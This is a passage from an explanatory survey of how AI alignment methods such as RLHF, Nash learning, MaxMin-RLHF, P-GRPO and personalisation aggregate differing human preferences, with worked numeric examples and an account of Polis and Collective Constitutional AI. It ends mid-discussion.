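| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal distribution, mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal distribution, 1st percentile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, 1st percentile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

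The cautious categorical model made about half as many of these mistakes as the ordinary one, and its agreement on helpfulness was 2 points lower. All the gain came from the cautious rule, since both new models did worse than the ordinary one when they used the mean. That rule might also protect a minority from replies it strongly dislikes, but it would discard replies that most people find useful and a few hate.

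### Average utility and distortion

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much average utility people lose when a method learns only from comparisons. They define distortion as

distortion = best achievable average utility / average utility achieved

A method's distortion measures its worst result over all possible populations. A distortion of 2 means that, in the worst case, people get on average half the utility they could have had.

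In this analysis, people sometimes choose the option they like less, and these mistakes turn out to be useful. Each person's choices follow a Bradley–Terry model based on their own utilities, which lie between 0 and 1, and everyone has the same β.

Suppose 55% of people value reply A at 0.6 and reply B at 0.5, while the other 45% value A at 0 and B at 1. The average utility is 0.33 for A and 0.725 for B. The majority only slightly prefers A, and the minority strongly prefers B. The result of pooling their comparisons depends on β:

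| β | Majority chooses A | Minority chooses A | A wins overall | Reply with the higher score | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 73% | 0% | 40% | B | 0.725 |
| 100 | 100% | 0% | 55% | A | 0.33 |

When β is 10, people in the majority often choose B because they only slightly prefer A, while people in the minority almost never choose A. How often the majority chooses B reflects how little they care, and the pooled data favour B. When β is 100, both groups answer consistently, so a difference of 0.1 counts as much as a difference of 1, and A wins with a distortion of 2.2. The result switches from B to A at a β of about 23.

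Developers could destroy this information by cleaning their data. Suppose β is 10 and an agent asks each person the same question nine times, then keeps only the most frequent answer. The majority would then choose A 93% of the time, and A would win 51% of the cleaned comparisons. The agent can safely use repeated questions to estimate β, as long as it doesn't replace the original answers with the most frequent ones.

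The information is also reliable only if everyone has the same β. If the minority's β is 1 instead of 10, its members choose A 27% of the time, and A wins 52% of all comparisons, although nobody's preferences have changed.

### How much any method must lose

Even when β is the same for everyone, some distortion is unavoidable. If each person makes one comparison and there are many options, Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

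D = (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

For large β, D is about β/2. When β is close to 0, D is close to 1, because the chance of choosing an option then rises almost in proportion to how much better it is. But the proof assumes unlimited data, and people with a very low β would have to answer an enormous number of questions before the agent learned anything.

These numbers, derived from their proof, show why the loss is unavoidable. Let β be 10, and suppose 4.8% of people value one special option at 1 and all the others at 0. The remaining 95.2% value the special option at 0 and all the others at 0.01. The small group's strong preference and the large group's weak one cancel out, so every comparison between two options splits 50–50. The special option has five times the average utility of any other, but the agent can't tell from the data which option it is. If the agent picks at random,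 it will almost always miss the only option the minority values.

If each person makes several comparisons, the agent could detect that a few people always choose the same option. Gölz and colleagues show that RLHF and similar methods still can't do better than D, because they use only the pooled totals.

### Why RLHF can do worse

Gölz and colleagues analyse RLHF in two situations. In the first, training can move the language model as far as it likes from its original behaviour. In the second, developers limit this drift, as they usually do in practice. They measure it with KL divergence, which grows as the trained model gives more weight to replies the original model would rarely have written. The limit changes the definition of distortion slightly, because the best achievable average utility must also come from a model within the limit. The table shows the results for large β:

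| Method | No limit on drift | Limited drift |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | between about β and about β²/4 | grows at least exponentially with β |
| Nash learning | about β/2 | about β/2 |
| Best possible guarantee with one comparison per person | about β/2 | about β/2 |

Direct preference optimisation has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis. All the results assume unlimited comparisons from people picked at random from the population, so any error from self-selection would be additional. They also treat each prompt separately and assume that the language model can learn any mixture of replies to it. The upper limit for RLHF in the first column holds only if the two replies in a comparison are independent draws from the same source.

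If people choose a worthless reply over a perfect one 1% of the time, β is about 4.6 and D is 2.34. The worst case for RLHF without a limit on drift is then between 3.1 and 5.5, according to Gölz and colleagues' formulas. These figures apply to the least favourable population, and a real population could lose much less.

Limiting the drift can make RLHF much worse, because the reward model may learn from comparisons of one set of replies and then have to choose among others. An example based on Gölz and colleagues' proof has three replies, with β = 10:

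| Group | Share of people | Value of P | Value of Q | Value of R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 99.98% | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Minority | 0.02% | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Nearly every comparison includes R, which almost everyone loves. P and Q both lose to R nearly every time, but Q wins slightly more often (0.025% against 0.022%) because the minority, one person in 5,000, always chooses it. The reward model therefore gives R the highest score and ranks Q above P. Suppose the original language model hardly ever writes R, and the limit on drift stops it from learning to. RLHF then trains the model to write Q rather than P, and average utility is 0.0002, whereas P would have given 0.1. Pooling does not always favour the majority, since in this case it lets the minority decide the result for everyone else.

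The example is extreme. A developer would need several million comparisons for each reply to reliably notice the difference between 0.022% and 0.025%. But with β at 4.6, a minority of 1.2% is enough for Q to rank above P, and the difference is easier to notice. Average utility is then about an eighth of what P would give.

This result depends on the mismatch between the replies people compare and the replies the model can write. Gölz and colleagues left open what happens without the mismatch. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) reports an answer from later work by Oko and colleagues. If both replies in every comparison are independent draws from the original model, and the developers cut off extreme reward scores, the distortion of RLHF grows only in proportion to β. This is much more favourable to RLHF, and many developers do collect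 comparisons of a model's own replies.

The guarantees for RLHF assume that the replies people compare are independent draws, which isn't true of every dataset. For Community Alignment, people were deliberately shown replies that differ from one another. Agents that pick the most informative pairs to compare also break this assumption. Gölz and colleagues prove that when pairs are chosen in a correlated way, the distortion of RLHF can be unlimited in the worst case. They raise the same concern about Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by fitting one Bradley–Terry model to visitors' choices, because it shows new and highly ranked models more often. None of this proves that these datasets produce bad results, but the guarantees don't apply to them.

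### Nash learning

Munos and colleagues proposed Nash learning from human feedback, which does not give each reply a single score. Developers first train a preference model that takes two replies and predicts how often people choose one over the other. They then look for a mixture of replies that no other permitted mixture would beat more than half the time. In a game where two players each pick a mixture and the one whose reply people prefer wins, both picking this mixture is a Nash equilibrium. With no limit on how far the model may drift from its starting point, the method is the same as a voting rule called maximal lotteries.

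In the first example, A beats each of the other replies 60–40, so a model trained with Nash learning always writes A, whereas one trained with RLHF writes B. Adding C, or near-copies of any reply, doesn't change the result of Nash learning.

Sometimes no reply wins a majority against every other reply. Suppose 40% of people rank the replies A, B, C, 35% rank them B, C, A, and 25% rank them C, A, B. A beats B 65–35, B beats C 75–25, and C beats A 60–40. A model trained with RLHF would always write B, which has the highest average win rate. A model trained with Nash learning writes A 50% of the time, C 30% and B 20%, and no other mixture beats this one. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) reports that Munos and colleagues saw this greater variety as one of the method's attractions. But these frequencies don't match the sizes of the groups. The 35% who like B best get it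 20% of the time, while the 25% who like C best get it 30% of the time.

Nash learning has the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee from one comparison per person. To prove this, Gölz and colleagues use the fact that the Bradley–Terry curve is steepest when two options are equally good and flattens as the difference grows. If U(x) is the average utility of x, its win rate against y satisfies

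P(x over y) − 1/2 ≤ β × (U(x)/4 − ℓ × U(y))

Here ℓ is (p − 1/2)/β, and p is the chance that a person chooses an option worth 1 over an option worth 0. Let x be the mixture that Nash learning finds and y the permitted mixture with the highest average utility. Since no permitted mixture beats x, the left side can't be negative, so U(y)/U(x) is at most 1/(4ℓ), which equals D.

The same argument doesn't work for RLHF, because the reply with the best average win rate can lose to the reply with the highest average utility. When there is no limit on drift, Gölz and colleagues have to apply the inequality twice, once to compare each of these replies with the average opponent, which gives D² instead of D. The proof for Nash learning holds for any way of choosing the pairs and any limit on drift.

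The method is harder to train in practice. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) explains that developers have to solve for both players at once instead of maximising one score. It also reports that one version of Nash learning won 59.8% of comparisons against the same model trained with RLHF in the original experiments on summarising text. This is a clear improvement on the measure the method is designed to maximise, but a win rate doesn't show whose preferences were served better and whose were served worse.

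### What the minority gets

Nash learning can't recover how strongly people prefer one reply to another if the comparisons don't contain that information. When there are only two replies and no limit on drift, a model trained with it always writes the one that wins more comparisons, as it would with RLHF. In the example with β = 100, the model would also choose A, losing more than half the achievable average utility and always giving a 45% minority a reply they consider worthless.

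Low distortion wouldn't guarantee the minority anything either, because distortion measures only average utility. If 90% of people value A at 1 and B at 0, and the other 10% value A at 0 and B at 1, always writing A gives the highest possible average utility. The distortion is 1, the best possible score for a single mixture, but the minority gets no utility. Gölz and colleagues accept that high average utility isn't sufficient and leave fairness to future work.

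Brodkey and colleagues tested what this means for particular groups, using ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. They treated the ratings as utilities and simulated one comparison for each person in the training data, in which the person chose the coffee they had rated higher. Nash learning then produced one mixture of coffees for everyone, with a limit on how far it could move from serving all four equally often. The six overlapping groups they studied were the whole population and groups defined by age, coffee expertise, gender, having children, and working from home. For each group, they divided the average utility of the group's own best mixture by the average utility the group got from the shared mixture.

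For the worst-off group, this ratio averaged 1.28 with Nash learning, so the group could have had 28% more utility. Serving the four coffees equally often, without learning anything, would have given a ratio of 1.12. Learning from the pooled comparisons raised the population's average utility but left several groups worse off than no learning. The researchers didn't test RLHF. They selected some groups because those groups' tastes differed from the average, so the figures don't describe a typical group.

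Learning did help the worst-off group in a second test, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 played 16 kinds of people and rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" The ratio was 1.36 with Nash learning and 1.74 with no learning. Two of the six answers were wrong and rarely anyone's favourite, so almost everyone gained when the system stopped giving them. The coffees had no such shared faults, and a gain for one group was more often a loss for another.

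## Training methods that separate groups

Developers can estimate each group's preferences separately instead of pooling everyone's comparisons. They then have to decide what the model should do when the groups want different things.

Suppose an agent must choose among three policies for a population that is 80% majority and 20% minority. The table shows what each policy is worth to a member of each group:

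| Policy | Majority | Minority | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.76 |
| Y | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| W | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.26 |

An agent that maximises the average picks X. The max-min rule, which maximises the payoff of the worse-off group, picks Y, because Y gives everyone at least 0.6.

The agent could also give each group influence in proportion to its size by using X 80% of the time and W 20% of the time. The majority then gets 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 on average, and the minority gets 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.34. If the agent can treat people differently, it can use X for the majority and W for the minority, and everyone gets 0.9.

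### Protecting the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) apply the max-min rule to language models in *MaxMin-RLHF*. They first prove that a single reward model must misrepresent groups with distinctive preferences. If s is a group's share of the population and d measures how distinctive its preferences are, the distance between the single model's parameters and those that would fit the group has a lower bound proportional to d × (1 − s). With only two groups, d is the same for both, so this lower bound is four times as large for a 20% minority as for an 80% majority.

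Their method trains a separate reward model for each group. At each training step, it calculates the average reward that each group gets from the language model's current replies. It then adjusts the language model towards the preferences of the group with the lowest average. The objective is to maximise

(lowest average reward of any group) − λ × drift

Here drift is the KL divergence from the original model, and λ (lambda) sets how heavily the method penalises it.

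This objective doesn't depend on group sizes. If the minority in the example shrinks to 1%, the average payoff from X rises to 0.893, but max-min still picks Y. Among 1,000 people, choosing Y instead of X means that 990 lose 0.3 each and 10 gain 0.4 each, for a total loss of 297 and a total gain of 4.

Protecting a small group can also produce the best average outcome. In an example from *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), 90% of people slightly prefer reply B to reply A, while the other 10% find B offensive. As with the Pell Grant, pooled training follows the majority's weak preference, so it picks B. Max-min training picks A, which has the higher average value.

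Max-min also needs information that comparisons don't contain. The Bradley–Terry model uses only differences in value, so adding 0.6 to all the minority's values in the table wouldn't change the choices it predicts. But the minority's payoffs would then be 0.8 for X, 1.2 for Y and 1.5 for W, and max-min would pick X instead of Y. Developers therefore have to choose a zero point for each group, perhaps the value of the original model's replies, and this choice can determine which group the method protects.

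Giving each group's reward a fixed weight avoids this problem, because adding a constant to one group's values raises every policy's score equally. *MPO* (2025) discusses this approach alongside max-min. The agent picks X if the weights match the group sizes, but Y if both groups have equal weight, since Y then scores 0.6, against 0.55 for X and 0.5 for W. The result still depends on the scale of each group's values, which comparisons also don't determine.

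Chakraborty and colleagues tested max-min only on groups they had constructed. In a small test with GPT-2, 80% of the preference data favoured positive film reviews and 20% favoured short ones. They used a sentiment classifier and a measure of length to determine which reviews were preferred. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but long reviews, while max-min produced positive, short ones. This was an easy case, because a review can satisfy both groups at once.

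In a larger test, GPT-4 simulated users with different tastes. When the two groups were equal in size, a pooled reward model predicted 66.8% of one group's choices and 70.4% of the other's. When one group was ten times as large, the reward model predicted 71.6% of the majority's choices but 42.0% of the minority's, which is worse than guessing.

The researchers then trained the language model Tulu2-7B. GPT-4 judged how often each group would prefer the trained model's replies to the original's. They did this for three pairs of groups:

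| Pair of groups | Max-min | Pooled, equal groups | Pooled, 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 57.5% and 60.0% | 56.0% and 52.0% | 55.1% and 45.1% |
| P2 | 54.5% and 56.0% | 53.7% and 54.0% | 54.0% and 46.0% |
| P3 | 57.8% and 55.6% | 55.9% and 52.6% | 56.0% and 45.0% |

The max-min models seem to have learned from equal groups, so the middle column is a fairer comparison than the 10-to-1 models. Max-min improved the result for the worse-served group by 5.5, 0.8 and 2.9 points over the middle column. The gains over the 10-to-1 models look large by comparison. The test used only 50 prompts, so differences as small as those over the middle column could be due to chance.

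### Influence in proportion to size

In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) define a group as all the people with the same favourite option. They want the agent to choose each option with a probability equal to its group's share of the population. Random dictatorship, which picks a person at random and chooses their favourite, achieves this, but the agent has to know people's favourites, and pooled comparisons don't reveal them.

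In the example, the majority ranks the policies X, Y, W and the minority ranks them W, Y, X. X therefore beats Y, X beats W and Y beats W, each by 80–20. A different population would produce the same three results if 60% ranked the policies X, Y, W, another 20% ranked them X, W, Y, and the last 20% ranked them Y, W, X. In that population, 20% of people like Y best and nobody likes W best. An agent that sees only the totals can't tell whether to give the 20% to W or to Y.

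Kim and colleagues' method works from upper limits instead. People always choose their favourite, so the group that likes an option best can't be larger than the option's lowest vote share in any comparison. If u is this lowest share, then u is 0.8 for X, 0.2 for Y and 0.2 for W. The method sets

probability of an option = u / (sum of u over all options)

This gives X a probability of 66.7%, and Y and W 16.7% each. In the original population, the majority gets 0.72 and the minority 0.38, compared with 0.74 and 0.34 from the exact lottery. The minority does slightly better because the method gives some probability to Y, although Y is nobody's favourite.

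Each group's favourite gets at least 1/(sum of u) of its proportional share, or 83% here. The agent can calculate this guarantee from the data. But Kim and colleagues prove that with M options, no method that uses only pairwise totals can guarantee more than 2/M for every population, which is 10% with 20 options.

The method also limits what a group can gain by lying. A group with share s can raise its favourite's probability to at most u/(u + 1 − s), which is 20% for W in the example. The minority can reach this limit by claiming to prefer X to Y, but Y then drops out of the lottery and the minority's payoff falls from 0.38 to 0.34. The guarantees cover only people's favourites, so little can be inferred from them about how satisfied a group is when it cares about its second choice.

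Kim and colleagues tested the proportional method on 100,000 comparisons sampled from 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. The film RLHF chose beat a randomly chosen film 77.8% of the time, and Nash learning did nearly as well, but under both methods at least one group's favourite was never chosen. Under the proportional method, the least well represented group's favourite was chosen at 49% of the rate proportional to the group's size, but the win rate against a random film fell to 59.9%.

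Developers can move between these results by raising a setting that shifts probability towards the options with the highest u. At the extreme, the method always picks the option that beats every other, if there is one. Kim and colleagues prove that no rule can both always pick that option and guarantee every group some fraction of its proportional share.

The proportional method worked less well for language models. With 1,000 simulated people who ranked ten colours, it gave the worst-represented group only 9% of its proportional share, compared with 0% under direct preference optimisation. When GPT-4.1 supplied the preferences, the method raised this figure from 38% to 50% for groups that differed in preferred style, but only from 13% to 14% for groups that differed in expertise.

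Even with an exact lottery, a minority user would get their favourite policy in only two replies out of ten. To do better, the agent has to know which group the user belongs to.

### Finding groups that nobody has labelled

Chakraborty and colleagues sort people into groups using expectation–maximisation. The method begins with one rough reward model for each group. For each person, it multiplies together the probabilities that each model gives to that person's choices, and assigns the person to the model with the highest product. It then retrains each model on the choices of the people assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing.

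In their test, the method sorted all 60 users into the correct groups by the fourth round. But the users were simulated and split equally between two groups, and the researchers set the number of groups in advance.

How well this works depends on how many answers each person gives. Suppose the two groups disagree on every question, and people give their own group's typical answer 80% of the time. If the minority is 20% of the population, someone who gives one answer typical of the minority is equally likely to belong to either group. After two such answers, the chance that they belong to the minority is 80%, and after three it is 94%. If the minority is 1% of the population, the chance after three such answers is 39%.

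MaxMin-RLHF ignores group sizes when it assigns people to groups, which makes small groups even harder to find. With a 1% minority and five answers per person, only about one in seven of the people assigned to the minority would belong there, even if both reward models were accurate. Max-min would then mostly protect atypical members of the majority. With 15 answers per person, about seven in ten would belong there.

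If each person makes only one comparison, the agent can't learn which answers tend to come from the same person. It therefore can't distinguish the two populations with identical 80–20 totals, however many single answers it collects. If everyone answers both "X or Y?" and "Y or W?", it can tell them apart, because nobody in the original population chooses Y both times, while 20% of the other population do.

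Asking people to compare three options instead of two can also help. An and Du describe work by Chidambaram and colleagues, who argue that developers should collect such comparisons because pairwise choices can be insufficient when groups are hidden. If each person picked the best of X, Y and W, one answer per person would be enough here. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) adds that a split in forced choices may come from lasting differences, from people with no preference who must pick something, or from both.

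One answer per person is sometimes enough to estimate the size of each group. In *Learning Populations of Preferences via Pairwise Comparison Queries*, Tatli, Chen and Korlakai Vinayak (2024) assume that each person has an ideal option and always chooses the option closer to it when given two. Suppose people differ only in how long they want replies to be. Someone who chooses 50 words over 150 must have an ideal below 100 words, and someone who chooses 150 over 250 must have one below 200. If 30% of one random sample choose the 50-word reply and 80% of another choose the 150-word reply, half the population wants between 100 and 200 words.

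Tatli and colleagues prove that this approach works when preferences vary along one dimension but can fail when they vary along several. If half of one sample wants long replies and half of another wants formal ones, the agent can't tell whether the same people want both. They also give a condition under which the approach still works with several dimensions. Even then, it estimates only how many people hold each preference. To learn which preference a particular person holds, the agent needs more answers from that person.

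Many public datasets can't be used for this because they don't record who made each choice. *From Efficiency to Equity* (Gowaikar, Berard et al., 2025) names several, including Anthropic's HH-RLHF, and calls for developers to publish anonymous annotator IDs. Without IDs, developers can't tell whether 1,000 comparisons came from one person or 1,000 people.

### Learning within each group

*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) tests whether separate reward models help when the groups have to be inferred. Their method, PA-RLHF, describes each rater by the average meaning and length of the replies they preferred. It sorts the raters into three clusters and trains a simple reward model on each cluster's choices.

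The 60 raters were simulated, with 20 preferring concise replies, 20 detailed ones and 20 technical ones. A single reward model for everyone predicted 46.9% of choices, and PA-RLHF predicted 67.9%. The gap between the best- and worst-predicted groups fell from 15.9 points to 9.6.

The three groups were the same size, although the paper presents this as a remedy for majority dominance and its results table labels one group the majority and the other two minorities. The test therefore shows only that conflicting preferences interfere with each other in a shared model. The paper held back a quarter of the raters for testing, or about 80 comparisons per group, so the narrower gap could be due to chance. The overall gain of 21 points is more convincing. Gopinadh and colleagues did not go on to train a language model.

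Rewards can also mislead a language model if some groups are harder to please. Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, address this by changing GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. In GRPO, the model writes several replies to a prompt, and each reply gets a training signal:

signal = (reward − mean reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

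The model becomes more likely to write replies with a positive signal and less likely to write those with a negative one. The P-GRPO version uses the mean and standard deviation of all rewards the user's group has given so far. Suppose rewards average 0.8 for majority users and 0.3 for minority users. A reply that earns 0.4 from a minority user then counts as better than usual, even though it would fall below the average for all users.

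In P-GRPO, the model receives information about the user, so it can learn to follow one preference for some people and a different one for others, rather than a compromise between groups. The method's change to the training signal is meant to help the model learn both preferences.

The paper gives an example of the problem with three groups, for which the model's replies succeed 90%, 10% and 50% of the time. A success gets a reward of 1 and a failure gets 0. Under GRPO, the average size of the signal is 0.6, 0.6 and 1.0 respectively, so the group with a 50% success rate has the most influence. Wang and colleagues say that P-GRPO corrects this imbalance, but putting each group's own mean and standard deviation into their formula gives the same three numbers.

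P-GRPO makes a difference when the model writes only a few replies to each prompt. With four replies and a 10% success rate, all four fail 66% of the time. When that happens, the model learns nothing under GRPO, because every reward equals the mean. P-GRPO gives all four replies a negative signal, because they scored below the group's usual average.

In the main test, the model predicted which of four films a real person had watched next. The researchers sorted people into ten clusters by age, gender and occupation, and people in the same cluster may not have had similar tastes. The table compares P-GRPO with ordinary GRPO and with variational preference learning, which infers hidden preferences for each user:

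| Method | Correct predictions | Gap between best and worst clusters |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.9% | 12.5 points |
| Variational preference learning | 75.3% | 23.2 points |
| P-GRPO, correct clusters | 75.7% | 11.3 points |
| P-GRPO, half the labels random | 74.3% | 12.0 points |
| P-GRPO, all labels random | 72.0% | 18.4 points |

P-GRPO was more accurate than GRPO, but the gap between groups barely changed. Elsewhere, the paper gives 65.8% for P-GRPO and 63.8% for GRPO in what seems to be the same test. With random group labels, the gap was wider than under GRPO, so sorting people badly can be worse for equality than not sorting them.

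The gap also depended on the number of clusters. It was 6.9 points with 20 clusters and 26.9 with 50, where some clusters had too few people. One shared history gave a gap of 10.1 points, slightly smaller than with ten clusters. There is therefore better evidence that separate histories improve accuracy than that they make it more equal.

The paper's other tests provide weaker evidence about groups of people. One used reviews that a language model wrote in the style of seven invented characters. Another grouped book reviews by star rating, although the same person can give different books different ratings.

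### A model for each person

People within a group still differ. In the jury-learning study, most of the improvement came from predicting individuals instead of groups. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues that developers should stop training models for an average user, who may not resemble anyone. If some people want a two-line definition and others want a worked example, a medium-length explanation may satisfy neither group. Someone with minority tastes in formality, detail and style gets a model that suits them in none of the three.

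According to Gârbacea, personalisation helps these users without making the service worse for anyone else. In the example, it is the only remedy that gives both groups 0.9. Gârbacea also reports that personalised models did 15–30% better than ordinary ones on LaMP, a benchmark of personalised writing and prediction. The amount of computing required is manageable, because developers can store a small set of extra parameters for each user and share the rest of the model. One existing system serves thousands of these sets from a single graphics processor.

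A harder problem is that most users supply little data. Gârbacea replies that a model can adapt to a new user from a few examples, and that the system can choose informative questions. But the model can adapt from so few examples only because it has learned from other users which preferences tend to occur together. Adaptation therefore works least well for people who are unlike those users, just as partial pooling most harms the most unusual groups.

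Gowaikar and colleagues studied this problem with real people by examining a widely used model that predicts which of two generated images a person will prefer. Among users with more than 20 test comparisons, the model was right 65.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 18.5 points between users. With 20 comparisons each, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 11 points, so the model probably predicts some people's preferences much less accurately than others'.

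They also tried giving a model a learned description of each person. Twenty-two people in Montreal, chosen for their diversity, had each compared at least 500 pairs of street photographs on qualities such as how welcoming a place looked. With the descriptions, the model predicted 50.2% of choices correctly, compared with 50.2–52.0% for four other methods. The test shows that 500 answers per person aren't always enough, especially when they are spread over 35 qualities. Because none of the methods worked well, it can't show that personalisation fails in general.

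Personalisation also requires the system to keep information that people may not want to share. Gârbacea warns that a model could infer someone's politics, health or sexual orientation from seemingly harmless style preferences, and recommends collecting as little as possible and letting users inspect, correct and delete what the system has learned. Wang and colleagues add that users should be able to see which group they are in, change it, or opt out. But someone who opts out goes back to the shared model. If people in a minority have more reason to worry about being identified, they may be more likely to opt out and lose the benefit of personalisation.

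Some behaviour has to be the same for everyone. Gârbacea would let users choose a model's tone, format and level of detail, but not its standards of accuracy or its rules against harming other people. On value-laden topics, Gârbacea would allow personalisation only with safeguards, partly because a model that always agrees with its user could isolate people with different views from each other.

Many decisions also have only one outcome for everyone. A town either adopts a proposal or doesn't, and a platform either removes a post or leaves it up. The agent then can't give both groups 0.9 and has to choose between X, Y, W and a lottery. Setting the limits on personalisation is also such a decision, since they bind every user. Gârbacea suggests setting them through open deliberation, with a way for people to challenge the result.

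## Polis, Collective Constitutional AI and the Habermas Machine

Decisions that bind everyone, such as how far to limit personalisation, need a single answer, and people may dislike every answer the designers thought of. Deliberation lets them write their own proposals, respond to other people's and change their minds. Polis, a website for public consultations, identifies statements that opposing groups both support. In its Collective Constitutional AI project, Anthropic used Polis to write training principles for a language model. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine drafts a joint statement for a small group and revises it after the members criticise it.

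### How Polis scores a statement

Polis dates from 2012 and is best known for a Taiwanese consultation on regulating Uber. An organiser chooses a topic and supplies some opening statements. Participants see one statement at a time and agree, disagree or pass. They can also submit statements for others to vote on.

*Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021) explains how the software finds groups of participants. The software records each agreement as 1, each disagreement as −1 and each pass as 0, and fills in missing votes with the statement's average. It then places participants on a two-dimensional map that keeps as much of the variation in their votes as possible, and divides them into two to five groups, choosing the number that separates them most clearly.

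Polis can then rank statements by "group-informed consensus". For each group, it estimates the chance that a member agrees, and it multiplies these estimates together:

score = product over all groups of (agreements + 1) / (votes + 2)

The added 1 and 2 make the estimate one half when nobody in a group has voted, and keep it away from 0 and 1 when only a few have. Suppose everyone in a group of 80 and a group of 20 votes on two statements:

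| | Agree in group of 80 | Agree in group of 20 | Overall support | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement 1 | 72 | 2 | 74% | 73/82 × 3/22 = 0.12 |
| Statement 2 | 52 | 13 | 65% | 53/82 × 14/22 = 0.41 |

Polis ranks statement 2 first, whereas a simple count would rank statement 1 first. The Computational Democracy Project, the organisation behind Polis, says in its guide *Group Informed Consensus* that even one small group united against a statement can stop it from scoring highly.

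The score also changes little when self-selection leaves one group underrepresented. In the hypothetical town, support for proposal X appeared to be 65.5% instead of 60% because fewer minority members answered. If Polis recognised the town's two groups, X would score 0.14 with everyone voting and 0.15 with only the 440 people who answered. The score depends on the share of each group that agrees, so the number of members who vote has little effect, provided those who vote are typical of their group.

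Multiplying the shares can favour the smaller group. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two groups make up 70% and 30% of participants, and 60% of all participants support a statement. Without the added 1 and 2, the statement scores 0.36 if 60% of each group supports it, but 0.43 if the whole smaller group and only 43% of the larger one support it. Remesh, a similar platform, uses the lowest level of support in any group, so the statement would score higher there if support were equal across the two groups.

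### Minorities that don't form a group

If the 20 people in the example vote like everyone else on most other statements, Polis may put 10 of them in each of two groups of 50. Statement 1 has 37 supporters in each group and scores 0.53. Statement 2 has 33 supporters in one group and 32 in the other, and scores 0.41. Statement 1 now ranks first, even though the votes on both statements are the same as before.

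A very small minority can lose its influence in the same way even if its members always vote together. If Polis puts a 10-person minority in a group of 500, its opposition lowers the group's support for a statement by at most about 2 percentage points.

How often this happens is unclear, but Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, shows that the number of groups depends partly on the software. Polis reported two groups in 74.6% of the conversations for which the number was available. It starts each update of the groups from the previous result. When Gelauff regrouped the final votes without that starting point, the number of groups changed in 42 of 112 conversations and rose in 33 of them. Gelauff doesn't claim that the new groups are more accurate, and could not use the published data to reproduce the groups Polis had reported. But a minority's power to block a statement can depend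 on which version the organiser uses.

Polis also usually leaves out of the groups anyone who cast fewer than seven votes, unless they voted on every available statement. In Gelauff's data, at least a quarter of participants cast six votes or fewer in their first session, and only about 8.5% returned for a second. The rule therefore probably excludes many people with little time or interest.

Organisers can protect a scattered minority by defining the groups themselves. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) groups participants by traits such as age, religion and political party, then scores each statement by its support in the group that supports it least. This helps only if the organisers know which trait matters and ask about it.

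Blair and colleagues instead divide the same people in many ways. For each other statement, they separate those who agree with it from those who don't, measure support on each side for the statement being scored, and average the results across divisions. If the score for each division is the product of the two levels of support, separating the 20 from the 80 in the example gives statement 1 a score of 0.09 and statement 2 a score of 0.42. A division unrelated to either statement gives 0.55 and 0.42. Statement 2 comes first only if more than about 27% of the divisions separate the minority from the majority. A minority that differs on just a few questions could still lose, but it no longer depends on a single division. Blair and colleagues also report that their scores are more stable than Polis's when many votes are missing.

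### Which statements people see

Most participants vote on only some of the statements, so Polis must choose which to show. It favours statements that are new, that separate people on the map, or that have received a lot of agreement. Agreement has a large effect because the formula for choosing statements squares it. According to Gelauff, after ten votes a statement that everyone supports is 121 times as likely to appear next as one that everyone opposes, other things being equal. By the same formula, if 16 of 20 people support one statement and 4 of 20 support another, the first is about 12 times as likely to appear.

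A minority's proposal can therefore stop reaching new people before many have considered it. This formula applied from 2018 until March 2025, when a bug made the choice random, and again from July 2026. Gelauff suggests measuring its effect by comparing conversations held with and without the formula.

Organisers can show everyone the same statements by approving only a few. In conversations with a short list, the typical participant voted on 93% of the statements available, compared with 15% in more open ones. But a short list gives organisers more control over what people can propose. Even in the more open conversations, organisers rejected 45% of the statements participants submitted.

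### From public statements to a constitution

Constitutional AI trains a language model to follow a written list of principles, its "constitution". *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the public could write that list. The researchers came from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation.

Collective Constitutional AI recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region. The recruitment company could not also balance the sample by race. The study excluded people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with friends or family, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. In a survey the paper cites, only 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT, so the filter could have excluded many people whom the technology would later affect.

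The researchers wrote 21 opening statements, and participants submitted 1,127. Participants had to vote on 30 statements before adding one, and they cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and requests that training on principles couldn't meet, such as having the AI report illegal activity. This left 275 statements.

Polis found two groups. Their reported sizes, 708 and 386, add up to more than the 1,002 participants. Huang and colleagues ranked the statements by group-informed consensus and kept the highest until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's existing constitution. The lowest score they accepted was 0.723. A statement with equal support in both groups needed about 85% in each to reach this score, and no statement could reach it with less than 72% in either group.

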